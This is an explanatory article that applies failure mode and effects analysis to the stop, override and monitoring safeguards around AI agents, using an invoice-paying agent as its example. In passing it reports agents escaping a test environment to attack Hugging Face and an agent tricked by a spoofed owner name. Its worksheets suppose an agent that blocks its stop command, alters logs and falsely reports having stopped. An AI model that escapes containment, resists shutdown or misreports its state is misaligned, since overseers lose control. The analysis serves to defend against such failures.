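# Failure Mode Analysis of AI Shutdown, Override and Monitoring Functions

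## What failure mode analysis is, and the three functions it is applied to

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) is an engineering method for working out in advance how something could fail. A team lists what each part of a system has to do, how it could fall short, and what would follow. The team then rates each failure by how bad it is, how often it is likely to happen, and how easily people could miss it, and gives attention first to those with the worst ratings. Carmakers, aircraft builders, chip plants and hospitals use some version of FMEA.

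The method can be applied to safeguards as well as to the things they protect, and artificial intelligence now has safeguards that need it. Companies run AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps by using tools such as email, code or payment services. To keep an agent in check, people need to be able to stop it, overrule it and monitor what it does, and any of these three functions can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face's own defences ended the intrusion and that OpenAI traced it to its agents only four days later.

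### How the worksheet works

An analysis starts from a function, which is a statement of what the thing must do, specific enough that someone can tell when it has not happened. For a household smoke alarm, it might be "wake sleeping people within a minute of smoke reaching the hall". A failure mode is a specific way of not performing that function, such as making no sound, making a sound too faint to wake anyone, or sounding ten minutes late. The effect is what follows, traced from the device (no sound) to the household (people sleep on) to the end result (they die in the fire). The cause is whatever brings the failure about, and it is easy to confuse with the mode. A flat battery is one cause of silence, but paint over the sensor is another, and a new battery would not fix that.

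Next the team notes the safeguards already in place and gives three scores from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Severity (S) rates how bad the effect is. Occurrence (O) rates how often the failure arises. Detection (D) rates how likely the failure is to go unnoticed in time, so that, confusingly, a high detection score means poor detection. Multiplying them gives the risk priority number:

RPN = S × O × D

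It runs from 1 to 1,000. Here is one worksheet row for the smoke alarm, turned on its side, with scores invented for illustration.

| Worksheet column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function | Wake sleeping people within a minute of smoke reaching the hall |
| Failure mode | No sound when smoke is present |
| Effect | People sleep on; death or serious injury |
| Cause | Flat battery |
| Existing safeguards | Low-battery chirp; test button |
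| Scores | S = 10, O = 4, D = 5 |
| RPN | 200 |
| Action | Wire the alarm to the mains and keep the battery as backup |
| Scores after the action | S = 10, O = 2, D = 5 |
| RPN after the action | 100 |

Mains power makes a dead alarm less likely, so the occurrence rating (O) falls. Severity stays at 10 because a silent alarm leaves sleeping people in as much danger as before. Lowering severity would require something that changes the outcome, such as a sprinkler.

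Under the usual ground rules, the team considers one failure at a time and assumes that everything else works, which can hide cases where one failure causes another. Suppose the smoke alarm also goes off whenever someone burns toast. That row might score S = 2, O = 8 and D = 1 (everyone notices), giving an RPN of 16, which puts it at the bottom of the list. But people who get tired of the noise take the battery out, which causes the failure in the row above, where the alarm stays silent. A good team will catch this, but the form doesn't require them to look for it.

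### Where the method came from

The US armed forces set out the procedure for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in 1949, in MIL-P-1629. NASA, which is sometimes credited with the method, issued its own procedure for the Apollo programme in 1966. The military text became a standard in 1974, and the revision that engineers still cite, MIL-STD-1629A, came out in 1980. The Department of Defense cancelled it in 1998 without a replacement, but military and space projects kept using it. The International Electrotechnical Commission issued an international standard in 1985, IEC 812, now numbered IEC 60812. Ford brought FMEA into the car industry in the 1970s, after the Pinto affair, and a US trade body, the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG), published a common manual in 1993. In 2019 the AIAG and its German counterpart, the VDA, published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority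 number (RPN) with a rating called action priority. Critics of the RPN object that very different combinations of scores give the same product.

For parts with known failure rates, the military tradition has a more quantitative option than scores from 1 to 10. The analyst computes a criticality number for each failure mode:

C = β × α × λ × t

Here λ is the part's failure rate, α the share of its failures that take this form, β the probability that such a failure leads to the stated effect, and t the operating time. The formula requires failure data from many identical parts. Nobody has collected such data for the safeguards around AI agents, so analysts have to use scores instead.

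### Shutdown, override and monitoring

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced work on an "AI kill switch" in September 2026 and said the phrase "means a lot of things, depending on who you talk to" (The Tribune, *California Governor issues Executive Order to hasten AI safeguards and “kill-switch” framework*). An analyst can avoid this ambiguity by starting with functions and considering devices later.

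A company might use an AI agent to pay supplier invoices. The invoice agent reads what arrives in a mailbox, matches it against orders and sends payments through the bank. A separate program, the monitor, checks the payments for anything odd. A clerk can hold a payment, and there is a stop command for the whole agent.

The shutdown function is everything needed to bring an AI system to a halt in a safe state and keep it there. For the invoice agent, this includes the person with authority to give the command, the command itself, whatever handles payments already in the bank's queue, and whatever prevents the agent from restarting overnight. The override function is everything needed for a person to reject, change or reverse a particular action of the system. For example, if the clerk sees an unfamiliar bank account on an invoice, she can stop that payment before the money leaves while the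 agent continues with the rest. The monitoring function is everything needed to observe the system, recognise trouble and alert someone or something able to act. An alert sent to a mailbox nobody reads is therefore a monitoring failure, even if the monitoring software is accurate.

These functions depend on one another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as monitoring plus intervening. To intervene, the overseer must understand that action is needed and have enough control to carry it out. The clerk gets much of that understanding from the monitor, so if the monitor misses a forged invoice, the clerk may not know to hold the payment, even if the hold button works. A monitor that catches every forgery is also of little use if the clerk cannot hold payments. Gaube and colleagues regard this as the most critical danger of badly designed oversight,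 because it leaves people with responsibility for preventing harm and an illusion of control.

Shutdown relies on override and monitoring in ways that are easier to overlook. Halting a model does not recall the instructions it has already issued, as Perez points out, so somebody may still have to cancel payments one by one, which is an override. Somebody also has to monitor the agent to confirm that it has stopped, which can be difficult because a crude stop, such as cutting the power, can destroy the logs. The monitor, the hold and the stop command may also all run on one server. If it crashes, the company loses all three at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure.

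### Failing in two directions

Perez uses the red stop button beside an escalator to show that even a very simple safeguard can fail in opposite ways: people may not press it when it is needed, or may press it when it is not. Before dawn on 27 February 2026, a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station outside Boston, and his clothing caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked button, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button unnecessarily stops the steps abruptly and can injure the people on them. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicizing its buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator caught a rider's clothing and strangled the rider. Boston ran a publicity campaign after the man's death, and when the same escalator trapped a second person in July, someone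 pressed the button within about two minutes. This is only one case, but it is consistent with the campaign having helped.

In engineering, a demand is an occasion when a protective function is needed. All the functions around the invoice agent can fail by not acting on a demand or by acting without one, which engineers call spurious activation.

| Function | No action when needed | Action when not needed |
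|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | The clerk gives the stop command and the agent goes on paying | A stranger's message halts the agent on the day suppliers expect their money |
| Override | The hold takes effect after the money has left | The clerk holds a genuine invoice and the supplier suspends deliveries |
| Monitoring | A forged invoice raises no alert | The monitor flags hundreds of genuine invoices a day |

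Perez describes a documented case similar to the stranger's message, in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because someone had changed his display name to match the owner's.

Spurious activation tends to be noticed straight away, because payments stop and people complain. A stop command that no longer works is a latent failure, which stays hidden until a test or a demand reveals it, so it will usually deserve a high detection score. This kind of failure is common in ordinary hardware too. In a 1991 US compilation of failures in relays, the electrically operated switches in many protective circuits, 55 per cent were failures to trip and 26 per cent were trips without cause.

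A team cannot always reduce both errors. A more sensitive monitor misses fewer forgeries but flags more genuine invoices, and a clerk who gets hundreds of false alerts a day will start to approve flagged invoices without checking them. Which error does more harm depends on what the system controls. A day without payments is a nuisance for the company, but an abrupt halt at a chemical plant can, as Perez notes, cause the release that the halt was meant to prevent.

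### Who requires these functions

The best-known stop requirement is Article 14(4)(e) of the European Union's AI Act. It requires that human overseers of a high-risk AI system be able to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state. This duty appears not to apply yet, because an amending law has moved the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026). Perez examined forty governance instruments, including statutes, technical standards and company policies, and found binding stopping requirements in seven. Only three of the seven, the AI Act, a Korean law and a Vietnamese law, provide for halting a system in operation. These laws give an FMEA team limited help. The AI Act does not define "safe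 state", and Perez found no instrument that fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when operation may resume. The team therefore has to write the requirement itself before it can decide, for example, whether the shutdown function has failed if the invoice agent takes an hour to halt and leaves forty payments half made.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on 23 July, would require the largest developers to keep a graded set of controls. Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists them: refusing new requests, cutting off users, reducing computing power, disabling single capabilities and shutting the model down. The Department of Homeland Security could order developers to use them after an incident that meets the bill's definition. The bill was still in committee on 26 November,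 according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the end of the current Congress. It covers only systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The invoice company falls far short of these thresholds, but the supplier of the underlying model might meet them. The bill also excludes incidents during structured testing, so it is doubtful whether the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI disclosed two days before the bill was introduced, would have counted.

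California has not imposed a kill switch either. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which Newsom signed on 18 September, set experts and state agencies to work on the question. Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* gives 16 November as the deadline for recommendations on whether to require an emergency switch for frontier models, the most capable ones, with an independent body continually verifying that it works. In FMEA terms, the verification is the more interesting part of the proposal, because a latent failure can go unnoticed for years in a switch that nobody uses, and repeated testing is the obvious way to lower that failure's detection score.

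### What can inform a score

Severity is the easiest score to estimate on paper. The invoice agent's payment limit and account access cap the loss from any one failure, and investigations of past accidents help by showing how far damage spread when people had assumed it would not. Occurrence is much harder to estimate. Researchers can order an AI system to stop a thousand times and count the refusals, but the resulting rate applies to the conditions they set up, and Perez cautions that such experiments show that a behaviour is possible without showing that it is common. Incident records, such as the 1,213 cases that Perez analysed, come from real use, but they omit unreported incidents and rarely include the occasions when a safeguard worked, so they lack the total needed to calculate a failure rate.

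The closest evidence for detection comes from tests in which someone plants misbehaviour and measures how much of it a monitor misses, how often the monitor raises a false alarm and how late the alert arrives. Mathematical work can prove that a given design gives an agent a reason to interfere with its own stop command. Such a proof is a reason to add a row to the worksheet, but it doesn't supply the number in that row. The number also depends on who is on the team, which researchers have tested by giving the same system to separate FMEA teams and comparing their worksheets.

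## Breaking the functions into steps and listing how each can fail

Engineers start with functional decomposition, which means breaking a function into the steps that must all succeed for it to work. They then ask how each step could go wrong. A worksheet row that reads only "the stop fails" is too vague to score. It could mean that nobody gave the command, or that the agent halted but its payments went out anyway, and fixing one of these problems would not fix the other.

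Suppose the company normally runs one copy of the invoice agent, and a scheduling program starts three more at the end of each month. All four log in to the bank with the same credentials, the passwords and digital keys that give a program access to an account. They put payments in a queue, and the bank pays out whatever is in the queue at four o'clock. The monitor reads each payment as it enters the queue and holds anything suspicious until the clerk approves or rejects it. The clerk can also hold other payments, and she or her manager can give the stop command.

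### The steps in each function

Monitoring has five steps: the monitor captures the payment, records it, judges whether it is harmful and raises an alert, and the alert reaches someone able to act. The later steps depend on what the monitor captures. In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) lists seven points at which a supervising program could observe an agent and step in: when the agent forms a plan, retrieves information, picks a tool, fills in the details of a request, sends it or receives the reply, and when the system seals the record. Existing systems most often check when the agent sends the request. The invoice monitor does much the same, so it captures a payment to a new bank account but not the email that led the agent to change the account.

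Override has six steps: the clerk has to notice a problem, understand it, decide to intervene, have the authority to do so and act in time, and her action has to take effect. The first three happen in her head, so testing the hold button cannot cover them. Organisations can easily leave it unclear who has the authority to intervene. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has urged them to decide before deployment who monitors an agent and who can stop it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*.

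Shutdown has nine steps. Someone triggers the stop, the system authenticates that person (checks their identity and their right to give the order), and the command travels to the agent. Every running copy halts. The company revokes the agent's credentials, deals with actions the agent has already sent out, and brings its unfinished work to a safe state. Somebody then confirms that the agent has stopped, and it stays stopped until a responsible person clears it to restart.

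Halting the copies and revoking the credentials are separate steps because they act on different things. Perez explains that a model cannot send an email or make a payment itself. It produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the account carries the request out. If one copy misses the halt command, cancelling its bank login still stops the program from carrying out that copy's payment requests.

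The NCSC's guidance, which MLex's *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning* (2026) dates to 20 August 2026, applies to several of these steps. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports the advice that organisations should be able to "pull the plug" quickly if an agent behaves unexpectedly. Doing so would stop the invoice agent but leave its payments in the bank's queue. The guidance also recommends a separate identity and short-lived credentials for each agent, according to a summary by Kelley Damore. A separate identity makes revocation much simpler because the company can cancel the agent's bank login without locking out the clerk. A login that expires after an hour limits the damage if everybody forgets to cancel it.

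In a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) propose a principle of interruptibility. People should be able to safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and the agent should not be able to tamper with the means of doing so. They make whoever controls the agent's computing environment responsible for halting the agent and, where necessary, reversing its effects. They also want developers to build these controls outside the agent's reasoning. The NCSC likewise warns against relying only on safeguards inside the model, because attackers can bypass them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

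### Six guide words

To search the steps evenly, a team can apply the same short list of guide words to each one. The technique comes from the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), which chemical engineers use to examine a plant section by section. Six guide words suit safeguards of this kind:

- absent: the step does not happen
- late: it happens too late to help
- partial: it covers only some of what it should
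- wrong target: it acts on something else
- unintended: it happens when nobody needs it
- not sustained: it happens and then lapses

Twenty steps and six words give 120 prompts. For monitoring, the answers might be:

| Step | Absent | Late | Partial | Wrong target | Unintended | Not sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | No payment data reaches the monitor | Data arrives after the bank has paid | Monitor sees amounts but no invoices | Monitor reads the test account | Monitor copies private mail | A software update cuts the data feed |
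| Record | No log entry | A crash wipes entries before the log saves them | Log omits who approved | Entry goes under another supplier | Log stores bank passwords | Log overwrites itself after a week |
| Judge | A forged invoice passes | Verdict comes after four o'clock | Monitor checks payments singly and misses a pattern | Monitor picks out the wrong invoice in a batch | A genuine invoice fails the check | Accuracy falls as suppliers change their forms |
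| Alert | No message goes out | Alerts go out in a nightly digest | Alert gives no reason | Alert names the wrong payment | Duplicate alerts flood the queue | One alert and no reminder |
| Reach someone able to act | Nobody reads the mailbox | Clerk sees it on Monday | Alert reaches the clerk but not her cover | Alert goes to IT staff, who cannot hold payments | Alert also reaches the suspect supplier | Clerk leaves and alerts still go to her address |

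For override:

| Step | Absent | Late | Partial | Wrong target | Unintended | Not sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Clerk overlooks the flag | She opens the queue after four | She sees ten flags of forty | She watches large payments while small ones go wrong | A harmless flag takes up her morning | Her attention fades by mid-afternoon |
| Understand | She cannot tell what is odd | She works it out the next day | She spots the new account but not the fake letter behind it | She blames the supplier for the agent's error | She reads fraud into a genuine change of bank | The next shift does not know the case |
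| Decide | She approves without reading | She waits for a second opinion | She rejects an invoice and forgets its duplicate | She rejects the genuine one of a pair | A slip of the mouse counts as a decision | She gives way when the supplier complains |
| Hold the authority | Nobody present may hold payments | Permission arrives the next day | She may hold only small sums | The right lies with IT staff, who do not know the suppliers | A temp inherits the right to release payments | Her access lapses while she is on leave |
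| Act in time | She forgets to press hold | She presses it after four | She holds two instalments of three | She holds the line above | She holds a payment by accident | She releases the hold to clear her screen |
| Take effect | Screen shows "held" and the bank pays | Hold reaches the bank after the money has left | Bank holds the money but the agent tells the supplier it has paid | Hold lands on a supplier with a similar name | One hold freezes the whole batch | Agent submits the payment again next day |

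For shutdown:

| Step | Absent | Late | Partial | Wrong target | Unintended | Not sustained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Nobody gives the command | Manager waits for proof | Someone stops the mail reader but not the payer | Someone stops a different agent | Someone stops the agent without cause | A colleague cancels the command |
| Authenticate | System accepts anyone's order | Login code takes ten minutes | System checks the name but not the person | System uses an old staff list | System locks out the real manager | Login expires halfway through |
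| Transmit | Command reaches no copy | Command waits behind invoices | Command reaches one server of two | Command goes to the test system | An old command arrives again | Copies that start later never receive it |
| Halt every copy | All copies carry on | Each copy finishes its batch first | Three copies of four halt | Monitor halts and the agent runs on | Unrelated programs halt too | Another program restarts each copy |
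| Revoke credentials | Bank login still works | Login works until midnight | Bank login goes, mail login stays | Company cancels the clerk's login | Cancellation cuts off a transfer midway | Automatic renewal issues a new login |
| Deal with actions already sent | Queued payments go out | Cancellation arrives after four | Staff cancel payments but not the emails promising them | Staff cancel genuine payments and leave forged ones | Staff recall money the company owed | Bank retries a cancelled payment |
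| Reach a safe state | Forty payments stay half made | Sorting them out takes a week | Books match the bank but suppliers know nothing | Money is safe but an urgent supplier goes unpaid | A restored backup lists paid invoices as unpaid | Late fees build up during the stop |
| Confirm | Nobody checks | Staff check the next morning | Staff check one server | Staff ask the agent whether it has stopped | Screen shows "stopped" when nothing has | Nobody checks again after an hour |
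| Stay stopped | Agent restarts with the server | Block comes after the first restart | Main copy stays down, a backup starts | Block covers only the old version | Nobody can lift the block after repairs | Manager allows a restart before anyone finds the fault |

A team would strike out a few of these entries as far-fetched. Others are causes and belong in the cause column of another row. A slow login code, for example, is one reason a stop might come late. But the list also includes failures that a team might well miss if it simply asked how the stop could fail, such as the monitor halting instead of the agent, or the agent resubmitting a rejected payment the next day. Both are plausible in ordinary software, where programs routinely retry failed operations.

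### Why an abrupt stop can do harm

Several failures in the shutdown table come from stopping too suddenly. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, from a category 1 stop, which brings the machine to a controlled stop before cutting power.

Whether a gradual or an immediate stop is safer depends on the machine. According to Perez, an escalator in Washington took about 60 inches to stop in ordinary halts so that riders kept their balance, while an emergency stop is immediate. A chemical plant can seldom stop immediately, because the running process keeps heat, pressure and reactive material in check. Automatic systems there shut the plant down in a set order, and engineers commonly design them so that a loss of power or signal moves the plant towards its safe state. These systems are also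 software and can fail like any other software. In 2017 investigators found malware in a Saudi petrochemical plant designed to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down, and without this spurious activation it might have remained a latent failure.

For the invoice agent, a category 0 stop would mean switching off the servers. If one copy had just told the bank to pay an invoice but had not yet marked it as paid, the bank would send the money while the company's books still showed a debt. In a category 1 stop, each copy would take no new invoices, finish or cancel its current one, write the record, and then lose its credentials. This is more likely to keep the books accurate, but it relies on the agent's own program to work correctly for another minute, which is a poor assumption if the agent is the problem. A sensible compromise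 is to allow the controlled stop a short fixed time and then cut access even if it hasn't finished.

Intermediate measures can sometimes avoid a full shutdown. Bengio and colleagues describe an IBM framework with a "containment ladder", which starts by slowing the agent's use of tools, then isolates sensitive resources, and keeps an irreversible kill switch for critical cases. Each rung would need its own rows on the worksheet, since slowing the agent can also fail.

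### Why rolling back does not undo what happened

After a bad stop, a company may want to restore the agent from a checkpoint, a saved copy of its earlier state. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies five problems that can arise even when the restoration itself works perfectly. The checkpoint may leave out part of what the agent needs. It may combine parts from different moments, so that a note reading "bank details checked" appears next to details nobody has checked. The world may have changed since the checkpoint was saved, for example if a supplier has closed its account. The agent may choose differently the second time and approve an invoice that it rejected before. Finally, a checkpoint from just before a payment contains no record of that payment, although the money has gone.

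The last problem leads directly to duplicate payments. Wu and colleagues built an invoice workflow in LangGraph, a widely used toolkit for agents, and one approval produced two payments. They also interrupted 30 payment workflows between making the payment and recording it. When the payment came first, recovery went wrong in 28 of the 30, typically by paying again. Reversing the steps did not help, and recovery went wrong in 29, because the agent could resume as if it had made a payment it never sent. The remedy has to involve the bank. For example, the agent could send the same identifier on every attempt so that the bank can recognise a repeat.

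The researchers caused every interruption themselves, so 28 in 30 is close to the β of the criticality formula, the chance of the bad effect once the failure has occurred. It doesn't measure how often a real agent crashes in that brief gap. In a wider trial, Wu and colleagues confirmed a lost record of an outside action in only 40 of 1,735 ordinary benchmark runs, mainly because few of those tasks had lasting effects outside the computer. Neither figure predicts how often a company's agent would lose such a record if it made payments all day.

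According to Tallam, an action can be blocked only until it leaves the system. After that, someone has to compensate for it with a second action, such as asking a supplier for a refund. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be compensated for at all. Tallam proposes sorting actions in advance by whether the organisation can compensate for them fully, partly or not at all, and requiring explicit permission for the last group. Tallam, who works at the software company Kamiwaza, has tested only the decision-making core of this design, not the full system on a live agent benchmark. However, an FMEA team could sort the actions without special software, using a list of everything the agent can send.

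### Six failure modes for the invoice agent

From the 120 entries, the team might carry six forward to a full worksheet before scoring any of them.

| Failure mode | Step and guide word | Effect | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The stop command reaches no copy of the agent | Shutdown: transmit, absent | All copies go on paying | Network fault; outdated address; agent interferes with the channel |
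| 2. The agent halts but queued payments go out | Shutdown: deal with actions already sent, absent | Company pays invoices it meant to stop | Procedure ends at the agent; nobody may cancel the bank's queue |
| 3. The clerk approves held payments unread | Override: decide, absent | Forgeries that the monitor caught go out anyway | Too many false alarms; deadline pressure; uninformative screen |
| 4. The monitor misses a harmful payment | Monitoring: judge, absent | Money goes to a fraudster and nobody knows to act | New kind of forgery; monitor cannot see the email behind the payment |
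| 5. False alarms hold valid payments | Monitoring: judge, unintended | Suppliers wait and the clerk's queue grows | Monitor too sensitive; suppliers change their forms |
| 6. Someone stops the agent without cause | Shutdown: trigger, unintended | No payments on the day they fall due | Weak identity check; test command sent to the live system |

Mode 2 needs its own row because a simple test of the stop command would miss it. The tester gives the command, sees all four copies halt, and records a pass while the queue is still set to run at four o'clock.

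Mode 3 is a known worry in the industry. According to Bengio and colleagues, both Perplexity and Anthropic have identified approval fatigue, the habit of approving prompts without looking, as a core vulnerability. These are the companies' judgements about their own kind of product, and they do not include how often it happens. However, Anthropic's data on its users shows that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. So a clerk who opens fewer held payments might be checking in some other way, and the team would have to watch her work to find out.

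The trade-off between missed forgeries and false alarms links modes 3, 4 and 5. Deciding who may stop the agent involves a similar trade-off. A stricter identity check makes a stop without cause less likely, but it can also delay a genuine stop or lock out the only person in the office.

### Checking the list against other people's lists

One way to test a list of failures is to compare it with one someone else made for another purpose. Perez describes six scenarios, drawn from research and documented incidents, in which a stop fails for different reasons. Each has a counterpart at the invoice company.

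| Scenario | Why the stop fails | Counterpart at the invoice company | Among the six modes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquidated portfolio | Agent sells investments faster than the owner can react | Clerk spots a forgery just after four o'clock | No |
| Kitchen fire | Only a child is present, with no account to stop the agent that runs the oven | Only a temp is in the office, with no right to hold payments | No |
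| Desalination plant | Halting the agent does not bring back the water supply it shut down | Agent stops and nobody remembers how to pay by hand | Barely; mode 2 also concerns the aftermath |
| Dual-use catastrophe | System may resist the stop, and proof of danger is scarce | Agent blocks the stop command and alters the log | As a cause of modes 1 and 4 |
| Drifting assistant | No single step justifies a stop | Agent accepts slightly larger mismatches each week | No |
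| Unstable approach | Pilot could abandon a bad landing but continues | Clerk recognises a problem and lets the payment go | Nearly, in mode 3 |

The six modes do rather badly here. The larger set of 120 entries does better because it includes holds that come too late, offices where nobody has the authority, and monitors that check payments one at a time and miss a pattern. A real team should add at least three rows to the short list and reword mode 3. According to Perez, only about 3 per cent of unstable landing approaches end in the required go-around, and many of the pilots who continue presumably know that the approach is bad. A clearer screen might help a clerk who has not read the invoice, but it would do little for one who has read it and fears annoying an important supplier.

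Resistance by the agent is harder to fit into an FMEA table. An agent that works against its own shutdown could at once block the command, alter the log and falsely report that it has stopped. Because each row in an FMEA usually assumes that everything else works, these failures would appear in three separate rows, each with the other two safeguards intact. The team needs an extra row for their common cause, the agent's resistance.

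Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, offer a second comparison. They adapt FMEA to AI systems in general and sort failures into four levels:

- technical component: a model makes a wrong prediction, or a data source breaks
- operational loop: an agent retries without limit or skips a check that should have stopped it
- agentic conduct: an agent does something outside its authority
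- network and governance: agents pass errors to one another, or people oversee them badly

Pan and colleagues' table lists twelve failure modes with causes, warning signs and controls, but no scores. Of the failures in the invoice worksheet, the monitor's errors (modes 4 and 5) fit their component level, and the two failed stops (modes 1 and 2) fit their operational loop. Unread approvals are harder to place, because Pan and colleagues treat people's overreliance on automation as a condition that affects whether anyone contains a technical failure. They also list kill switches and human confirmation as controls, whereas the worksheet treats both as functions that can fail. The two analyses complement each other, and a company would need both.

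The invoice worksheet misses a failure at the network level because each of its 120 entries concerns a single step of a single function. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If the invoice monitor uses the same model as the agent, a forgery that deceives one may well deceive the other, so the company has less protection than two independent checks would provide.

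They also describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No component seems to have failed on its own. System-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis that looks for unsafe control actions and interactions, suits such cases better than FMEA.

Both comparisons turned up failures that the six modes had missed, which is good evidence that the short list was incomplete. Finding nothing new would not have proved the list complete, because people who write such lists read much the same research and incident reports and can share blind spots. A grid also covers only the steps that somebody thought to write down. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that their principles do not deal with retiring an agent. If the invoice company replaces its agent next year and forgets to cancel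 the old one's bank login, that failure belongs to none of the twenty steps, which all assume that somebody wanted to monitor, overrule or stop a working agent. Separate teams may also produce different lists for the same system, and finding out whether they do would take experiments on the teams themselves.

Analysis on paper is even less useful for estimating how often failures occur. Pan and colleagues use accounts of incidents only to classify causes, and decline to calculate rates because they lack totals such as hours of use. A grid of guide words doesn't contain those totals either. False alarms and a lost stop command each take up one row of the worksheet, even though the company might see false alarms every day and never lose a stop command.

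## Scoring severity, occurrence and detection

The six failure modes that the invoice team carried forward still need scores. A score is only useful if two people would give it for the same reason, so each scale needs anchors, which are short written descriptions of particular scores. Five anchors, at 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10, are probably enough. The team can use the other numbers for cases between two descriptions.

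### Severity: the harm on the day the function is needed

The team rates severity as the harm that would follow if the function failed when needed, because a broken stop command does no harm until someone needs it. False alarms and needless stops occur when the function isn't needed, so for these the team rates the harm caused by the unneeded action.

Conventional severity scales don't fit AI shutdown, override and monitoring functions well. In the car-industry scale that the FAMU-FSU College of Engineering reproduces, 10 is a hazard that arrives without warning, and the lowest scores depend on how many customers would notice a squeak or a rattle. For a system that can act for hours by itself, it matters more whether people can undo the harm and how far it spreads. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) rates agent failures on both, as well as on how much autonomy the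 agent had at the time and whether anyone could detect the failure before it did harm. An FMEA team should leave detectability out of the severity score because detection has its own score and would otherwise count twice.

| Severity | Harm if the function fails on a demand | At the invoice company |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing that anyone has to put right | A payment waits ten minutes |
| 3 | Staff can undo it within days, and few people feel it | Payments go out a day late |
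| 5 | Staff can undo it, but only with weeks of work or at some lasting cost | A hundred suppliers wait a month, and some then demand payment in advance |
| 7 | People can undo only part of it, but it has a known limit | Some of one day's payments go to fraudsters for good |
| 10 | Nobody can undo it, and it has no clear limit or spreads to other organisations | Fraudulent payments continue until the account is empty |

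A failure often causes several kinds of damage in sequence. A forged invoice might put a false entry in the books, then a payment in the queue, and finally money in a thief's account. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (Karim, Sitharaman et al., 2026) counts only the last consequence, so that an analyst doesn't count the same harm more than once. The invoice team can follow that rule and score only the lost money.

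Scores from different scales are not comparable. A hospital whose agent orders medicines would reserve 10 for deaths and might score the loss of a day's payments as 5.

### Occurrence: two frequencies in one score

The chance of harm depends on how often the function is needed and how often it fails when needed. A company that faces one fraud attempt a year, with a monitor that misses half of all attempts, should expect one successful fraud every two years. So should a company that faces a hundred attempts a year with a monitor that misses one in 200. The first company needs a better monitor, while the second needs to reduce the number of attempts.

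A single occurrence score hides this difference. It is clearer to score only the function's failures and write the number of demands per year in a column beside the score.

| Occurrence | How often the function gets it wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Less than 1 time in 1,000 | The stop command fails once in 2,000 rehearsals |
| 3 | About 1 time in 100 | The clerk's hold reaches the bank too late once in a hundred attempts |
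| 5 | About 1 time in 10 | The monitor passes one forgery in ten |
| 7 | About 1 time in 3 | The clerk approves a third of the forgeries that the monitor has held |
| 10 | Nearly every time | Nobody can cancel the bank's queue, so payments always go out after a stop |

If a function can act when it shouldn't, the team measures how often it does so as a share of the times it should have stayed idle. A monitor that holds one in ten genuine payments would score 5 for occurrence.

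The team needs a numerical requirement to count failures. Lundteigen and Rausand's *FMECA* gives the example of a shutdown valve that has to close within 15 seconds, so closing in 16 seconds is a failure. If the invoice team requires every copy of the agent to halt within a minute, a stop that takes ten minutes counts as a failure on demand, even though every copy eventually halts.

Accendo Reliability's *The Scale from Remote to Certain* advises teams to set occurrence independently of severity and detection, basing it on field history, earlier test results and experience with similar systems. Keeping occurrence independent is hard because people are tempted to give a frightening failure a high occurrence score. Field history is thin for AI safeguards, so the team will have to rely on tests or calculations based on them.

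### How often a standby function fails

A stop command is rarely used, so its chance of failing when needed depends on how often hidden faults arise and how often someone tests for them.

Let λ be the rate at which hidden faults arise and T the time between tests. Suppose that λ is 0.1 a year, or one fault every ten years on average, and that staff test the command once a year and repair whatever they find. Straight after a test the command works. After a time t the chance that it contains a fault is about λt, which rises steadily to about 10 per cent just before the next test. The average over the year is half of that:

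average probability of failure on demand ≈ λT / 2 = 0.1 × 1 / 2 = 0.05

Monthly tests reduce T to a twelfth of a year and the result to 0.0042. This change alone lowers the occurrence score from 4 (one failure in 20) to 2 (one in 240).

Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this probability is also the share of the test interval during which the function is out of action. With yearly tests, the company would unknowingly lack a working stop command for about 18 days a year. They also note that the probability doesn't depend on how often demands arise, so the team multiplies it by the demand rate to estimate how often a stop will fail. If someone needs to stop the agent once every two years, yearly tests give 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 failed stops a year, or one every 40 years.

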